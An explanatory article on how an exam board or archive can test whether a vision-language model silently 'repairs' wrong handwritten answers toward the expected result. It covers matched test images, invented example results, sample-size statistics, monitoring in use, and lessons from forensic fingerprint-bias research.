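Published repair rates are a poor guide to any particular job. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested models on new handwriting, the rate ranged from about 1% to 8% across models on the same sums, and it changed with the image and the wording of the instruction. An exam board or archive therefore has to test its own reader on the kind of pages it handles.

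A hypothetical exam board wants a VLM to transcribe short sums written by 14-year-olds so that an ordinary program can compare each answer with the key. About a fifth of the answers are wrong. The board decides in advance that the VLM may repair at most 1% of clearly written mistakes, or about two undeserved marks per 1,000 answers.

### Deciding what a faithful output is

Before any model reads a page, the board writes down the correct output. If a pupil crosses out a 3 and writes a 5 above it, the output should be 5. If the pupil writes the 5 on top of the 3 and both are visible, the board accepts either 5 or a flag. An archive would need similar rules for accents, abbreviations and words split across lines.

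The rules for cleaning up text before scoring determine which repairs the test can detect. Lee and colleagues removed special characters and merged spaces, which is reasonable for web pages. A scorer that also ignored accents could not detect a reader correcting them.

Flags need a limit, because a reader that flagged every answer would never make a silent repair but would save no work. The board allows flags on up to 2% of clearly written answers. Answers of "inconclusive" pose the same problem in research on fingerprint examiners. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* shows that these answers can change how good the examiners appear, as can the number of trials and the proportion of true matches.

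### Building matched pairs

The board asks 300 people to write out digits and signs, and assembles one set of sums from each person's handwriting:

| Version | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37 × 9 = 333 | Ordinary accuracy |
| Wrong | 37 × 9 = 533 | Repairs |
| Without meaning | 37 △ 9 = 533 | Ordinary misreadings of the same digits |

The correct and wrong versions should differ only in the changed digit. An early version of the program behind DiploMat sometimes used different drawings of an unchanged digit in the two images, so Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had to generate all their images again. Subtracting one image from the other reveals such mistakes.

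The choice of wrong digit also affects the result. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama placed the same handwritten digit in two different sums, where the alternative supported by the arithmetic was the digit that models most often confused it with. The effect was about two thirds as large when the alternative was chosen at random. The board should copy the kinds of mistakes its pupils make, or test similar and dissimilar digits separately.

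The board then makes each version at three levels of legibility by fading only the changed digit. Fading the whole image could also hide the 37 × 9, which leads the reader to expect a particular digit. A few people read the digits cropped out of the sums to check how legible each level is.

An archive could do the same with *avejas* and *abejas* by putting each word in a sentence about honey and, for the version without meaning, in a list of unrelated letter strings.

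### Scoring the outputs

The board's VLM reads each image once. For the wrong sums, the invented results are as follows. The last column gives how often the VLM wrote the same "correct" number, such as 333, when a triangle had replaced the operator:

| Changed digit | Copied | Repaired | Misread in another way | Flagged | Same number without meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 282 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
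| Faint | 246 | 21 | 15 | 18 | 6 |
| Barely legible | 150 | 45 | 45 | 60 | 30 |

Repairs are five times as common for barely legible digits as for clear ones, but 30 of the 45 repairs to barely legible digits would probably have happened without any arithmetic. Subtracting such repairs gives an estimate of the arithmetic's effect, which rises only from 8 repairs for clear digits to 15 for barely legible ones. To estimate undeserved marks, the board should use the full 45, because a pupil gains the mark whatever caused the misreading.

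With clear digits, the VLM wrote the correct number ten times, nine of them in real sums. If these were ten different sums and arithmetic made no difference, each case would be equally likely to occur in either version, and at least nine would fall in the real sums only about 1% of the time. So the arithmetic very probably matters. Only one case fell outside the real sums, which is too few to estimate by what factor it matters. The confusion null gives a steadier estimate because it uses the model's misreadings of every digit.

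A test report should list any unusable outputs in a separate column. Lee and colleagues compared scores only on pages that a model had processed successfully in every version, which left 456 of 500 English pages for Gemini-3-Flash and 255 of 500 Chinese pages for a small Gemma model. That is fair for comparing versions of a page, but a board also has to deal with the excluded pages. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama keep unusable outputs in the total and count them as not repaired, so a model that often fails to produce a sum can have a low repair rate for that reason alone.

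A test can also define repair too strictly. Eight of ten models changed 85 × 5 = 415 to exactly 85 × 5 = 425. Under Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's rule, a transcription with 425 but the wrong operator does not count as a repair. An exam board that marks only the answer should count it, because the pupil would still get the mark.

### Keeping the image and changing the question

Next, the board shows the VLM the 300 clear wrong sums again, in new conversations, and asks only for the changed digit. The VLM gives the digit from the correct answer twice, compared with nine times when it transcribed the whole sum. The handwriting is the same in both tests, so it cannot explain the difference.

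The comparison does not reveal how the model arrives at the wrong digit, because asking about one digit also changes the kind of answer required. It can also fail because the model gives unusable answers, as one model did more than 70% of the time when Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked for the digit at a numbered position. A box around the digit would help, as long as the same box is on the board when the model is asked for the whole sum.

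The board should also try its questions on typed sums. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama gave models typed sums that were wrong and asked what number the student had written. One model instead gave the correct result in 30% of its answers and another in 19%, although there was no handwriting to misread. A question that produces such errors on typed text is a bad test of reading, and the board should reword it.

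### Comparing three answer keys

If the VLM will also grade, the board has it read the same images without an answer key, with the right key and with a wrong one. It must report the number it reads as well as the mark it gives. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it misread 533 or read it correctly and gave credit anyway.

For 37 × 9 = 533, the right key is 333 and the wrong key might be 433. Across the 300 clear wrong sums, the invented results are:

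| Key shown | Read as written | Read as the correct answer | Read as the wrong key's answer | Other or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 282 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Right | 270 | 21 | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong | 276 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The right key adds 12 repairs. This is the figure that matters for marks, but it doesn't show the cause, since a key might simply prompt the model to do the arithmetic. Neither the ink nor the arithmetic supports the wrong key's 433, so the rise from 1 to 11 with that key must come from the key itself. For a fair comparison, the wrong key's digit should look about as much like the written digit as the right key's does.

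The board repeats all this with correct sums, because a test that uses only wrong answers can't show the benefit of an answer key. It then has the grader mark a typed version of each answer, to measure errors of judgement separately from errors of reading.

### How many trials are enough

Nine repairs in 300 is a rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%. The whole interval is above the board's limit of 1%, so the VLM fails.

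Even with no repairs, the VLM would only just have passed. If the true repair rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no repairs in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *n* = 300 and *p* = 0.01, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so 300 trials with no repairs still allow a rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after no repairs is 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no repairs.

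Small tests also fail good readers. The board passes a VLM only if the upper 95% limit on its repair rate is below 1%. A model that truly repairs 0.3% of wrong sums would have these chances:

| Independent trials | Most repairs allowed | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 41% |
| 500 | 1 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 99% |

The trials have to be independent, and repeated readings of the same image are not. A model that misreads one person's 5 will probably misread it again. If each group of related readings has *m* members and the correlation within groups is *r*, then

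effective number of trials = total readings / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Suppose the board reads each of its 300 sums three times and the correlation between readings of the same sum is 0.7. The 900 readings then give as much information as 900 / 2.4 = 375 independent ones. Taking several sums from one writer also reduces the effective sample size. If 60 people had each written five sums, with a correlation of 0.1 between sums by the same writer, the 300 sums would be equivalent to about 214 independent ones, and finding no repairs would leave an upper limit of 1.4% on the repair rate.

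Kawakatsu and Ishiyama allow for this by resampling writers. Their program repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time using a new random set of writers and all of those writers' sums. This also protects against the influence of a few writers with unusual handwriting. In one of their tests, a single writer accounted for 27% of a model's relevant errors.

Resampling understates the uncertainty when there are no repairs, because every new sample also contains none. Gemma-4-12B made no repairs in 900 readings when instructed to copy mistakes, so the interval for its ratio runs from 0 to 0. The upper limit on its repair rate would be 0.3% if all 900 readings were independent, and 2.8% if the readings from each of the 105 writers either all contained repairs or all contained none.

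A test can therefore end in a pass, a fail or no decision. GPT-6.1 Sol's result on the handwritten sums counts as no decision. Treating every result without a significant effect as a pass would wrongly encourage a board to run very small tests.

### From repair rates to undeserved marks

A false pass is a wrong answer that receives the mark. If repairs are the only cause, then

false passes per 1,000 answers = 1,000 × share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers repaired

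If a fifth of the answers are wrong, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama estimate that the ten open models would give 2 to 16 false passes per 1,000 answers. On photographed solutions, they found that 7 to 32% of wrong answers passed, which would mean 14 to 64 false passes per 1,000.

For the invented board, suppose that 90% of pupils' digits are clear, 8% are faint and 2% are barely legible. The repair rates at the three levels were 3%, 7% and 15%, so the average is

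0.90 × 3% + 0.08 × 7% + 0.02 × 15% ≈ 3.6%

With 200 wrong answers per 1,000, this comes to about seven false passes. If 60% of pupils got the question wrong, it would be about 21.

These figures assume that pupils' mistakes resemble the planted ones. Many wrong answers differ from the right one in several digits or in length, and a model is less likely to repair those. If half the pupils' wrong answers were of this kind and the VLM never repaired them, the estimate would fall from seven to between three and four. The board can check old exam papers to see how many wrong answers differ from the right answer in only one digit.

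### Checking a system in use

A test run before launch is weak evidence of how the model will behave after the supplier updates it. Grabowski warns that results depend on the exact version, and found that one Gemini model returned badly formed output through an outside service but not through Google's own. A board should repeat its test whenever the model, the prompt or the service changes.

Between tests of the grader, an exam board can plant wrong answers among pupils' real ones. Volunteers copy the wrong answers onto ordinary answer sheets, which go through the same scanning and grading as the pupils' sheets. The board removes the planted sheets before it calculates any pupil's grade.

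Planting wrong answers is an efficient way to find repairs. At the invented board's rates, about 1 in 28 planted mistakes would receive the mark. Someone checking ordinary awarded marks would have to look at about 115 to find one false pass, because most are for correct answers.

Suppose a better VLM normally repairs 0.5% of mistakes. The board plants 100 wrong answers a week and investigates if at least three receive the mark. At that rate, this would cause a false alarm in about 1.4% of weeks. If an update raised the rate to 5%, the board would have an 88% chance of noticing within a week. It should plant correct answers too, in case an update makes the system reject more of them.

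A second check is to run a traditional recogniser on the same answers as the VLM and have a person review any disagreements. Traditional recognisers almost never restored the expected form in the tests on scrambled words and sums, so they should disagree with most of a VLM's repairs.

Grabowski's results give an estimate of how many wrong letters a second program would catch and how many answers staff would need to check. When they could see the answer key, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted 11 wrong letters and Grok-4.3 accepted 193. An older program trained to find letters accepted only 2 on the same exams, so it must have disagreed with Gemini on at least 9 of the 11 and with Grok on at least 191 of the 193. But the older program also rejected 183 correct answers, so staff checking every answer that Gemini accepted and the program did not would look at up to 194 answers, or about three per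 exam.

Rereading each page with Gemini but without the key would expose at least 10 of the 11, probably with fewer checks. However, both readings could contain the same repair if the expectation came from a sum on the page or from the model's own knowledge. A traditional recogniser is more useful for catching those repairs, if it can read the handwriting at all.

Most disagreements will come from errors by the traditional program. Grabowski examined 229 letters that the program got wrong and Gemini, without the key, got right. The program had found no letter in 92 cases and the wrong letter in 137. Sometimes a letter written above the table had shifted every answer after it by one column. Staff who see mostly false alarms may begin to approve the VLM's reading out of habit, so some of the planted mistakes should also go into their queue.

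**Saving the image.** The board should store a crop of every answer, along with the VLM's reading, the model version and the prompt. A checker can then transcribe the crop before seeing either machine's reading, so that neither reading influences the transcript. If the board discovers a fault months later, it can also find and correct the affected marks. The crop should include some of the surrounding page, or it will cut off answers that pupils wrote outside the box.

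### Fixing the transcription before the key appears

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they compare a trace from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked on the print so that they fitted Mayfield's better (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014, *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison*). According to *Biased and Biasing*, this error was partly why the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on examining the evidence first.

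Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out a procedure called linear sequential unmasking:

1. The examiner studies the trace and records what it contains, without seeing the suspect's sample.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in each part of this analysis.
3. Only then do they see the sample.
4. They may still change the analysis, but only within limits, and they must document every change.

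An earlier version from 2008 allowed any number of documented changes. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest several possible limits, such as a maximum number of changes or a rule that examiners may add features but not delete them. Another option is to let examiners revise uncertain judgements, but either forbid changes to confident ones or require a second, blind examiner for them.

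For an exam board, the pupil's page is the trace and the answer key is the sample. The VLM transcribes the page without the key in its context, and the system locks the transcription. A program or a second model then compares the transcription with the key. If the key suggests another reading of an uncertain digit, a person checks the cropped image of that digit. The VLM is not allowed to change a digit that it recorded as certain.

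The evidence from forensic science is mixed on whether making examiners analyze one print before seeing the other prevents bias. Ulery and colleagues had 170 fingerprint examiners each compare 22 pairs of prints, using software that enforced this order and recorded every change. In 90.3% of the identifications, the examiners added or deleted minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or divides, after seeing the second print. Most of these changes may not have been biased, since nearly all the identifications were correct and the second print could draw attention to real details. But the order alone did not stop examiners from changing their first analysis.

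In the one false identification, the record showed that the examiner had first marked 17 minutiae, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13. This was the most extreme revision in the study. A reviewer looking for unusually large changes could have found it, although the same examiner had kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons. The study had no group that saw both prints from the start, so it cannot show whether the procedure reduced errors.

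Two experiments compared different orders, and neither found a benefit. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, mostly without experience, to estimate whether a fictitious offender would reoffend. They first scored the case on a standard scale and then decided how closely to follow its result. Irrelevant details influenced that decision equally whether people learned them before or after using the scale. In a similar experiment in *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 people assessed a victim's statement. Background information did not affect their scores on four specific criteria, but it strongly affected their final judgement of the statement's credibility, whatever the order.

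Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride objected that the full procedure would exclude irrelevant information instead of presenting it later. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychologists assessing offenders often cannot exclude it. They agreed that their experiment tested only the order of information and that studies should also test the other steps, such as documenting changes.

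For grading, the lesson is that delaying information does not protect a judgement people make after they receive it. In both experiments, participants had all the information by the time they gave their final answer. When the answer is a letter or a number, the board can avoid this problem by having a program calculate the mark from the locked transcription. A VLM also has an advantage over a person, because it can start a new conversation that contains no trace of the key. Grabowski's comparison of grading with and without the key is the best evidence that withholding it helps machines, but doing so also led to correct answers being rejected, so people still need to look at uncertain readings.

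Someone marking an essay or a proof has to see the answer key, so locking the transcription first keeps the key from influencing the reading, but it can still influence the mark. Hiding the key also doesn't remove expectations that come from the page itself. Dror and colleagues note that the meaning of the words in a handwriting sample can influence the examiner.

### Testing a remedy on right and wrong answers

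Having failed the first VLM, the board tries two changes. One is an instruction to copy mistakes exactly. The other is to have the model read each symbol separately. It tests both on the 300 clear wrong sums and their 300 correct partners, with these invented results:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | False passes per 1,000 | False rejections per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
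| Original | 9 of 300 | 6 of 300 | 6 | 16 |
| Instruction to copy | 3 of 300 | 9 of 300 | 2 | 24 |
| One symbol at a time | 1 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 0.7 | 160 |

Reading one symbol at a time would be the best choice if we tested only on wrong answers, but it would also reject one correct answer in five. The tests on real models found similar trade-offs. The instruction to copy slightly lowered accuracy on correct sums for most of Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's models, but lowered it by 12 points for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

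The instruction looks like the better option, but with three repairs in 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. The board also used these sums to choose between methods, so the better result may be partly due to luck. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama kept the handwriting for their main test separate from the handwriting in their pilot runs, and they advise against using the main test set to tune a model. The board also keeps its final test separate, collecting sums from 1,000 new people. This time the VLM repairs four of the clear wrong sums, which puts the upper limit at about 0.9%, and rejects 28 of the correct ones. The VLM meets the board's limit on repairs, and the board plans for staff to reread about 22 correct answers in every 1,000, along with the wrong ones that the VLM rejects.
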